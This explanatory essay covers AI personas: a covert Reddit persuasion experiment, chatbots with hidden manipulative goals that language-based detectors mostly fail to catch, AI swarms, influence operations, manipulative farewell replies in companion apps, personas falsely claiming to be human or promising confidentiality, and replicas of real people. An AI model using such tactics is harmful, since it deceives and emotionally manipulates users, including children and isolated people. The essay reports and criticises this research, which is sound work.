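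The moderators learned about the experiment only after it had ended. On 26 April 2025 they told the forum about it, listing some of the invented identities and linking to a draft of the results. According to the draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. Tailored comments earned them about 18% of the time and untailored ones about 17%, a small difference that fits the other evidence on microtargeting.

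The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. They objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee, which had reviewed a plan based on general values. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using archived posts from the same forum, without experimenting on the forum's users.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but at first it said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The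 researchers then decided not to publish.

People on the forum discussed painful subjects with bots posing as a rape victim and a counsellor, and some may have confided things they would never have told a machine. The researchers' best defence is that people behave differently when they know they are in a study, so paid volunteers can't show what a hidden bot would achieve on a real forum. That is true, and propagandists won't ask for consent either, but the importance of a question doesn't give researchers a right to draw such confidences from people without asking.

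The experiment also produced no evidence on whether false biographies persuade people, though they were the most offensive part of the deception. It compared tailored comments, untailored comments and comments in the forum's usual style, but not the same comments with and without a false biography. Because the full study was never published, outsiders can't check whether the human comments were a fair comparison, for instance whether they answered similar posts with similar care.

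### A chatbot with a hidden interest

Researchers can study deception with people's consent. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, deceived them during the study, and explained everything afterwards. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not whose interests it served.

Each participant chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. The investing statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. For some, the model had a hidden harmful goal, such as selling something, collecting personal data or making the user dependent on it. For others, it had a hidden goal meant to benefit the user, or no hidden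 goal.

Giving the chatbot a harmful goal doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. If 30% of people would have moved that way anyway, doubled odds would mean about 46%. The study also reports an average change of 15.8 points, but this figure counts changes in both directions and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden goal, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The researchers measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

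The study suggests that such chatbots are hard to catch by scanning their language. Shen and colleagues tried four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Nearly all of the scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed, and the best had a correlation of only 0.14. Asking a language model to predict the change directly worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but its predictions were still typically off by 14 to 17 points. A chatbot can steer someone with advice that sounds reasonable and contains no obviously manipulative sentence.

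These users already knew they were talking to an AI, so telling them that doesn't address the problem. They needed to know that the adviser had something to sell. A human financial adviser on commission raises the same concern, but a client can ask who pays the adviser, and in many places the law requires an honest answer.

### One operator, many voices

A hundred personas making the same case can make it look as though everyone already agrees. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how a "swarm" of AI agents could do this. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in different words, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate across several platforms.

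Older bot networks were easier to catch because their accounts posted the same text at the same times. Each account in an AI swarm could have its own style, slang and posting habits. One might complain about a hospital in a parents' group, and months later another might mention the same hospital to people discussing football.

Invented personas are dangerous because people reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose Ruth thinks the hospital is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that each independent complaint doubles the odds that it is unsafe. Five complaints raise the odds from even to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. If one operator wrote all five, Ruth's reasoning is sound but her count of independent complaints is wrong. The five should count as one at most, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Even that is too high if the operator made the complaint up.

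Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm could also harass a journalist until she stops writing, while making the attacks look like spontaneous public anger. Or it could fill the web with false stories so that future language models learn them. They point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose sites copy articles across hundreds of domains and attract few human readers, which suggests that the articles are meant to be collected as training data.

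These are mostly forecasts, and the article says they depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward. It doesn't measure a swarm changing public opinion. It mainly proposes that platforms look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether posts are true. That way no one has to decide what is true, but real protest movements are coordinated too, and a poorly designed detector would silence them. Proof that each account belongs to a different person would help more directly, though it raises privacy problems.

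Suspicion does harm even where there is no swarm. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people facing a human opponent recognised them as human only 52% of the time. If users start dismissing unwelcome opinions as the work of bots, real people will lose their audience, and an operator who wants confusion may welcome being exposed.

### What real campaigns have achieved

Known campaigns look more like traditional propaganda produced with AI help than like autonomous swarms. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI banned in October. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough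 that officials publicly denied them.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names. The operators also used AI to write social media comments, which appear to have drawn little attention.

In both campaigns, the most successful material reached people through an institution they might already trust, or one that looked respectable. When an editor accepts an article from an invented journalist, the article gains the outlet's readership and reputation, which a comment from an unknown account lacks. Generating text easily doesn't seem to have been enough by itself. However, OpenAI's account can't show how many people believed any of the material, and an official denial may mean that the material had influence or only that the press office was cautious. The account also covers only operators OpenAI caught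 using its own service, so more skilful ones may be missing.

### The case against mass persuasion

Sceptics have a strong argument that AI-written messages and personas will change public opinion much less than the experiments suggest. Getting people's attention is harder than writing persuasive text, and AI doesn't give them more time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in a political conversation. Outside a study, most people would close the window, and those most willing to stay may already have firm views.

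The standard example is Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts on Twitter before the 2016 election. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could overcome the limits of a human-run operation. But more and better posts won't help much if they keep reaching the same small group.

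The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was the AI's effect on charitable giving. If a campaign got 2% of a country's adults into conversations like these, the average shift across all adults would be about 0.04 points on a 100-point scale once the effect had faded. Opponents can also use the same models to cancel part of that shift.

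This argument is persuasive when applied to fake accounts that try to win over a whole country through conversation. It is weaker for a campaign in the last weeks before a close vote, because in the 2025 experiments about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. It also has little bearing on harassment or false consensus in a small community, where a few dozen convincing accounts could make up most of the apparent participants and ruin a local doctor's reputation without changing national opinion.

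The argument is weakest for chatbots that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some ask about politics, money or health. A company that secretly biased such a chatbot's advice wouldn't have to invent a person or compete for attention, because its users return on their own. Repeated conversations could also renew an effect that would otherwise fade, although no experiment has yet followed people through months of biased advice.

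## How companion personas hold on to their users

Some people return to a chatbot mainly for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had turned to AI for companionship, emotional support or a chat within the previous twelve months, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Replika, Character.AI and similar apps are built for companionship.

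### How a companion is built

Like any persona, a companion starts from a character description. Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI users create the characters themselves and publish them for others to talk to. A shy person can use one to rehearse an awkward conversation with a patient listener, but anyone can also publish a character who plays a jealous boyfriend or a "psychologist" with no training.

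The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so an app that offers memory has to store past chats and feed parts of them back. A user then doesn't have to explain again that her mother is ill. But the company holds a record of what she fears, and she loses the shared history if she moves to another app. Character.AI's users talk with characters for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

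A companion may seem to care about a user by writing that it missed her or is proud of her. Such messages can comfort people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an experiment in which a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, largely because users felt heard. But these messages can also make users feel responsible for the software's happiness.

Most companion apps earn from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, which all bring in more when users stay longer or keep coming back. But computing costs also rise with every conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). An app with a flat monthly fee therefore profits most from subscribers who renew but talk little, while one that shows advertisements can earn from each extra minute.

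Developers can also make an app clingy without meaning to. They usually train models on people's preferences in short conversations, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a warm, friendly model appeals most in those conversations.

### What companions reply when users say goodbye

The best evidence that companions work against their users concerns what happens when users try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, rising to more than half among some of the longest conversations. A company can therefore often tell when a user, especially a keen one, is about to leave.

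The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers classified the replies by hand. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

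Next, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. When they said goodbye, Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics copied from the apps. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

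| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| The companion will suffer ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hint of something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
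| Restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The most effective tactic was the hint, in which Jessie wrote that she wanted to say one more thing before the user left. People then sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. Curiosity explained much of this difference. After the other tactics, anger explained more than curiosity did, as people wrote back to object. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the longer stays.

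Politeness also kept people talking. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and participants answered courteously in 43% of them. One reassured Jessie that she had been "more than enough". In three-quarters of the conversations, people repeated that they wanted to leave.

Part of the difference in these results is ordinary turn-taking, because the neutral goodbye closes the conversation while "one more thing" invites an answer. A friendly question that wasn't designed to keep the user talking would have been a fairer comparison. The longest average stay was only about 80 seconds longer than the neutral one, and nobody has shown that such replies bring people back the next day.

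The audit also doesn't show that the companies wrote these replies on purpose. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character that a user designed as a possessive lover will object when someone leaves. Advertising doesn't fully explain the pattern either, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements and Chai had the lowest rate of the five. Still, Flourish's result shows that companies could remove these replies, and a company that profits from them is responsible for keeping them.

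The last column of the table suggests that companies have a reason to drop the arm-grabbing and keep the hints. People recognised every tactic as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but the hint didn't make them any keener to quit. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

### What trials show about attachment and loneliness

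Lonely people are more likely to look for company from a chatbot, so a survey that finds companion users lonelier than others can't show that the companion made them lonely. Following people over time only partly solves this problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The companion may be replacing friends, but the same pattern could appear if people lost friends after a divorce or a house move and then turned to the companion.

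Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people at random. They took an open model, Llama 3.1, and found a direction in its internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They could then turn this behaviour up or down:

h′ = h + λ · v

Here h is the model's internal representation of the text, v is the direction, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model's replies were warm, with jokes and claims of feelings and experiences. At λ = −1 they were cold and formal. An ordinary instruction to be friendly would have been less exact, and participants could have overridden it in conversation.

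In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could use their earlier chats.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, increased. Over the month, people with a relationship-seeking version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew slightly each week. At the same time, they felt less and less understood. Afterwards, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

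Researchers found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to some habits. A relationship-seeking model produced about one more case per 23 people than a cold model did. When people also talked about personal matters, as companion users do, the increase was about one case per 11 people, or 9 percentage points.

This pattern is much milder than addiction. It comes from trends in questionnaire answers, and it also appeared among users of the cold versions. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose a daily routine as well as a chatbot. Still, the dose of warmth had a causal effect. Attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at 0.28, with the trend rising.

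People easily noticed when the model could use their past chats, but this memory had little effect on their attachment. Users found the relationship-seeking versions more personal even when those versions had no access to past chats.

After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. They improved people's mood a little after each conversation, but this effect shrank over time. People who discussed personal matters ended up in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. Talking about politics may have done some good, though people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

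The trial compared kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether having a companion is better or worse than having none. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that comes closer to answering that question. Every day for 21 days, 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Claims that companions are inherently addictive go beyond this evidence, although three weeks of assigned chats may reveal little about someone who chooses to talk to a companion for hours every night.

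### The users who benefit

Many users say that a companion helps them, and the trial results are consistent with that. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews research in which companions relieve loneliness in the moment, which is most useful to isolated people. It also finds that heavy, dependent use can deepen loneliness, particularly among people with little human support. Someone who talks to a companion on a bad evening may feel better than if they had spent the time alone, but may also have fewer friends after a year of such evenings.

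An average effect near zero can also hide gains for some people and losses for others. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults, most of whom probably had other people to talk to. A housebound widower has less to lose and more to gain if a chatbot takes up his evenings. For him, the fair comparison is often with having no one to talk to, and no trial discussed here made that comparison over months.

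### Personas that claim to be human

Some companion personas tell users they are human. In November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked seven characters on five platforms whether they were human. Phillips reports their answers in *The Ticker Tape*, published by the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank. Pi replied that it was an AI, and one character on Nastia said it was "not quite human". The other five claimed to be human, with varying degrees of confidence. A second Nastia character called itself "fully flesh and blood" and asked whether Phillips had been talking to "sketchy characters". An Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI said it was "quite human". One on Nomi said it definitely thought it was human, but when pressed it conceded that it was "a Nomi" and couldn't say whether it was truly an AI.

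These seven short exchanges show that the platforms didn't reliably prevent such answers, even though Pi's answer suggests that doing so isn't hard. They are too few to show how common such answers are.

Some answers are also more deceptive than others. Nobody who talks to the Oscar Wilde character thinks Wilde is alive, so its reply is part of the role-play, as was the reply of a Kindroid character who claimed to travel through time. The second Nastia character talked like a stranger on a dating site, and nothing in its answer showed that it was a simulated character.

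### The defence that it is all fiction

A company can reply that users chose to talk to a character, that a notice identifies it as AI, and that breaking character would spoil the fiction, as it would if an actor stopped a play to deny being Hamlet. This is a good defence for many adults. Someone who writes a romance with a vampire character knows that its claim to be 400 years old is part of the story, and doesn't need protection from it.

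The defence fails when a user acts on a statement in real life. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI "therapist" that two consumer groups tested. "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," it wrote, and it called this a promise. The therapist was fictional, but anything a user confessed to it would have been real and stored on a server. A year or two later, such a chat could be among the assets in a bankruptcy auction.

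A notice is also unlikely to have a lasting effect. Most of Kirk and colleagues' participants still believed after a month that AI isn't conscious, but those who used a relationship-seeking model were 11 points more likely to feel that AI seems conscious, and agreed about 5 points more that it really is. A single conversation had no such effect on their beliefs. A notice reading "this is an AI" doesn't correct this change, because these participants already knew they were talking to an AI and had changed their minds about what an AI is.

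Neither this trial nor De Freitas and colleagues' experiments included children, who may find it harder to keep in mind the difference between a character who cares and software that writes caring sentences. Most of what is known about children comes from lawsuits and investigations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that children told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. People don't usually confide such things to a character they regard as make-believe. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small share of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often responded inadequately or harmfully.

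A reasonable rule would let characters stay in role until a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person, or seems to be in danger. Sincerity is sometimes hard to judge from text, but wrongly staying in character with a frightened teenager can do much more harm than needlessly interrupting a story, which only annoys the user for a moment.

### Why knowing it is an AI doesn't prevent attachment

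Attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain bonds between people, offers one reason users stay with companion personas. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains that people become attached to someone they experience as safe and reliable. A companion answers at three in the morning and never seems annoyed or bored. Users come to experience it as safe and reliable because of how it behaves, and the experience is the same whether or not they know that software produced it.

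Readers also grieve for characters in novels they know are invented. But companion personas, unlike novels, can generate messages that plead with users to stay when they try to leave.

Knowing that a companion is an AI sometimes hurts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) studied companion users' conversations, and one participant felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. Another wrote to her companion, "I don't know what changed between us". The first participant already knew they were talking to an AI, so a pop-up reminder would have told them nothing new and might have made them feel worse.

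The experiments also suggest that disclosure is not enough. De Freitas and colleagues told their participants that Jessie was an AI, and the farewell tactics still worked. Disclosure works well to correct the belief that a companion is a person, as does an honest answer when a user asks directly. California and the EU now require disclosure in some form. But it does little about hints, guilt or a design that rewards dependence. Those require limits on what the companion may do, starting with a rule that it let people leave when they say goodbye.

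### The cases against Character.AI and Replika

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose teenage son died by suicide, brought the best-known lawsuit in 2024. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, for CNN, reports that the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with her in January 2026. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) adds that the settlements covered families' cases in Colorado, New York and Texas and still needed court approval. A settlement does not decide whether the chatbot caused the harm, so these cases set no precedent on that question.

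Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025. The states weren't satisfied, because the change was voluntary and a new owner could undo it (Illinois Attorney General, *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY*, 2026). Kentucky has sued the company separately.

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and also mentions high development costs, so the bankruptcy can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

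The company then put its platform up for sale, along with the chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it, and the company asked the court to keep its financial backer secret.

Dent (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, that Smirks and Pangs had won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction. Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney is to pay $20 million to license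 some of the technology. The court must still approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI now says it will not transfer under-18 accounts or their data to the buyer, while adults' chat histories will move with the platform so that those users can continue their chats. This only partly meets the states' main demand, because they also objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors, and some of those people have since turned 18.

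Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that three organisations complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in January 2025 about Luka, the maker of Replika. They alleged that Luka used fake testimonials and sales tactics that exploited vulnerable users. Such a complaint asks the agency to act but does not prove the allegations. Four months later, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million for weak age checks and for processing users' data without a proper legal basis.

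Regulators can also hurt the people they mean to protect. When Replika restricted its romantic features under regulatory pressure in 2023, users described something like grief. Character.AI's users faced a similar loss in October, when the company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if there was no suitable buyer. A court or regulator that ends a harmful service should probably give attached users notice, a copy of their chats and somewhere to turn for help.

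## How replicas speak for real people

Unlike a companion, which can have any character its maker likes, a replica represents a real person, who may object to the answers it gives in her name. Most research so far has examined how often those answers match hers. But even a fairly accurate replica has to fill in answers to questions she never discussed.

### Building a replica from an interview

The simplest method is to give a language model a record of the person and tell it to imitate them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, did this for 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer with a synthetic voice talked to each of them for about two hours about their life story, family, work, health, money and politics. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Whenever the researchers asked a replica a question, their software gave the model that person's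 whole transcript and told it to answer as them.

Developers can train a model further on someone's messages. They can also have a model score her personality and then write from the scores. If the replica needs to speak, another model learns her voice from recordings, and a third can animate a photograph of her.

### How accurate the copies are

To test the replicas, the researchers used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' lives and opinions. The replicas chose the same answer as their originals 68.85% of the time. People aren't fully consistent either, and when they took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25% of their own answers. The researchers divided the first figure by the second:

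normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The replicas got about three in ten answers wrong, so the 85% figure is not the share of answers they got right. Replicas given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. Replicas built from bullet-point summaries of the interviews still scored 0.83, so the content of the interviews mattered more than the way people spoke.

In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues ran the same transcripts through a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 questions that the interviewer had more or less asked already, such as whether the person was married. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built replicas from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and the replicas 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation.

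| What the model knew about the person | Park and colleagues: identical answers | Peng and colleagues: closeness of answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.734 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.748 |
| Interview | 69.4% | – |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | – |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

The columns use different measures. The second scores how close a replica's answer is to that of the person it copies. If the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale and the replica answers 6, it scores 0.83, while random answers average 0.629. By that measure, giving replicas hundreds of a person's own answers did not detectably improve on using demographics alone. The personal answers helped predict who would score higher or lower than other people, but the correlation was only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone.

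These replicas were reasonably well made. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives their earlier accuracy, on questions closer to the ones they were built from, as 72% raw and 88% normalised. The two teams' findings most likely differ because they used different kinds of questions. An interview covers the facts of someone's life and many of their settled attitudes, which the General Social Survey also covers, but it reveals much less about how they would react to something new. Park and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, since neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of how people would play games for real money. Several of these researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, although they collected the data before it existed.

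A replica can also score well by answering as most people would. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models asked to imitate individuals often stayed close to the population average, so a low average error didn't prove that a model resembled the person. Nobody in these tests talked to a replica. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% figure comes from recorded answers, with no check over a longer period and no judges who knew the person well. Such a judge, for example a widow, would probably notice errors that a questionnaire misses.

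### When people judge their own profiles

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) had the people being replicated do the judging. Their system, ASPECT, searched 90 days of meeting transcripts and chats from each of 20 employees at one organisation for examples of 23 habits, such as humour or talkativeness. It used these examples to rate each employee on 92 statements from a standard questionnaire about communication style. The employees rated themselves on the same statements.

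The two ratings were identical 24% of the time and differed by an average of 1.39 points on a 1-to-5 scale. ASPECT did better at picking out each person's relative strengths. It greatly overrated how precise people were, probably because they edit what they write at work.

The employees then reviewed the evidence, habit by habit. In 411 reviews, they agreed with ASPECT's rating 141 times and rejected it 142 times. They replaced their own rating with ASPECT's in 31 cases and chose a rating in between in 42, so the person's own view isn't a perfect standard either. Some of ASPECT's errors came from mistaking job duties for personality. For example, it rated a project manager who discussed risks as a worrier. It also misclassified a sarcastic remark as sentimental.

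Finally, the employees compared three unlabelled replies to imagined situations at work. They ranked the reply based on ASPECT's profile first in 42.5% of cases, a generic reply in 32.5%, and one based on their self-ratings in 25%. The advantage over the generic reply was small, and some employees would have preferred no imitation at all. "It is the wrong personal," one complained, comparing it to a mask moulded to somebody else's face. The colleagues who would receive such replies took no part, and they may be less able than the person being imitated to tell when the imitation is inaccurate.

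### A question the original never answered

Suppose a woman named Carol gives a long interview before she dies, and her daughter has a replica made from it. In the interview, Carol describes herself as "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations" (the words of one of Park and colleagues' participants), but she never mentions the death penalty. Her daughter asks the replica whether Carol supported it.

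The transcript doesn't contain an answer, but it does include Carol's description of her politics, and the model's training data contain many people who describe themselves that way and oppose the death penalty. The replica therefore answers that she was against it. If 80% of such people oppose it (an invented figure), this is a sensible guess. But replicas of a hundred women like Carol would probably all give the same answer, and twenty would be wrong. Those twenty would be replicas of the women who disagreed with their own political side, perhaps because of something that happened to them, so the replicas are most likely to misreport views that set a person apart from her group. Peng and colleagues list stereotyping among the main distortions they found.

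The daughter then asks why, and the model gives a reason, such as that no government should have the power to kill. But Carol may have opposed executions only because courts make mistakes. So even when the replica gets Carol's position right, it can leave her daughter with a false memory of how her mother thought.

Guesses like this are common. Park and colleagues had an AI model check 200 of the interview transcripts against 150 survey questions. People had stated their answers to 10.5% of the questions and stated or implied them for 41.4%. For political attitudes and votes, the figures were 2% and 26%. About 74 of every hundred political answers would therefore have no clear basis in the interview, though many would still be right. The replica gives every answer in the same confident first person, so the daughter can't tell which ones are based on what her mother said.

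More material would reduce the guessing but not end it, because people keep asking about new things. It would be better for the replica to show its sources. The model that checked the transcripts had to cite a passage for every answer it classed as stated or implied. A replica could do the same when it answers Carol's daughter, and tell her when her mother never discussed a subject. This would feel less like talking to Carol, so a company selling replicas might hesitate to build it.

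### Living people who send a stand-in

A living person can at least correct her replica. McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced the term "mimetic model" for a system trained on one person's behaviour in a particular domain to simulate what that person would do in new situations in that domain. A program that plays chess in one player's style is fairly harmless, but a clone that chats with someone's friends affects people who expected to hear from the real person.

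In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) discussed eight ideas for such clones with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn. One clone would like and comment on friends' posts to keep its owner visible. Another would write messages declining unwanted invitations. The researchers also used GPT-4 to build simple working clones of six participants, and 18 of the participants' friends could talk with the clones.

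Participants saw convenience and comfort in the clones, but also expected them to make people more suspicious online and owners less authentic. They tended to adapt their own behaviour to the clone's to avoid awkward mismatches. For instance, if a clone is chattier than its owner, friends will expect the owner to be just as chatty in person. Most of the clones existed only as drawings and descriptions, so the study is better evidence of people's fears than of how they would behave after a year with a clone.

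Delegation does little harm when the other person mainly wants the result, such as a time for a meeting. The clone that comments on friends' posts is harder to defend, because a friend's comment matters mostly because it shows she read the post. The owner is also responsible for what the clone promises, so a friend who shows up for a dinner that only the clone agreed to can fairly complain.

### Replicas of the dead

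The dead can't correct their replicas, so relatives and companies decide how the replicas behave. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge explored the risks in 2024 through three invented services. In the first, a woman makes a free chatbot of her grandmother, which later recommends a food delivery company in the grandmother's voice. In the second, a dying mother leaves a chatbot for her eight-year-old son, and it starts writing as though they will soon meet. In the third, a man secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a replica of himself. After his death, one of his children ignores it and gets a stream of emails from it. The other talks to it, finds it exhausting, and can't cancel because the contract was their father's.

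These thought experiments don't show how often such things happen, but they do show that a replica can be true to the dead person and still wrong the living. The father agreed to everything, but his children never did. The advertisement would be objectionable even if the grandmother had liked the food, because it uses her granddaughter's grief to sell something.

In May 2025, Chris Pelkey's family played a video in an Arizona court that used AI to recreate his face and voice. The court was sentencing the driver who had shot him dead in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. The video opened with an explanation that AI had recreated Pelkey. The replica then told the killer that "in another life, we probably could have been friends", and expressed forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. She wasn't ready to forgive the man herself, but believed her brother would have been.

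The judge praised the video and found the forgiveness genuine. He still imposed ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecution had asked for, so it is unclear whether the video helped or hurt the defendant. The defence said it would appeal.

Pelkey's sister chose the replica's words, and she knew him far better than any language model could. But hearing them from his own face made her belief about him sound like his decision. If she had told the court, "I think Chris would forgive you", everyone would have understood that this was her belief and could have asked what it was based on. The notice at the start dealt with the technology, but the court most needed to keep in mind who had chosen the words. Courts that let families speak for a victim would lose little by having them do it in their own voices.

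### Imitating people without their consent

Impostors can use a much less accurate replica than families need. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that, according to a State Department cable, someone had used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people through the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. US officials suspected the impostor was trying to get information or access to accounts. One official called the attempts unsophisticated and said they had failed.

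A voicemail lasts a few seconds and gives the listener no chance to ask a question, so whoever copied Rubio's voice hardly needed to predict his views. The same goes for a fraudster who rings a mother in her daughter's voice, crying about a car accident. The mother recognises the voice and has no time to question the rest. Public figures are easy to copy because there are many recordings of them, but a few videos on social media can be enough to copy anyone. The best defence is to hang up and ring the person on a number you already have, which works however good the copy is.

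### Does a synthetic face put people on their guard?

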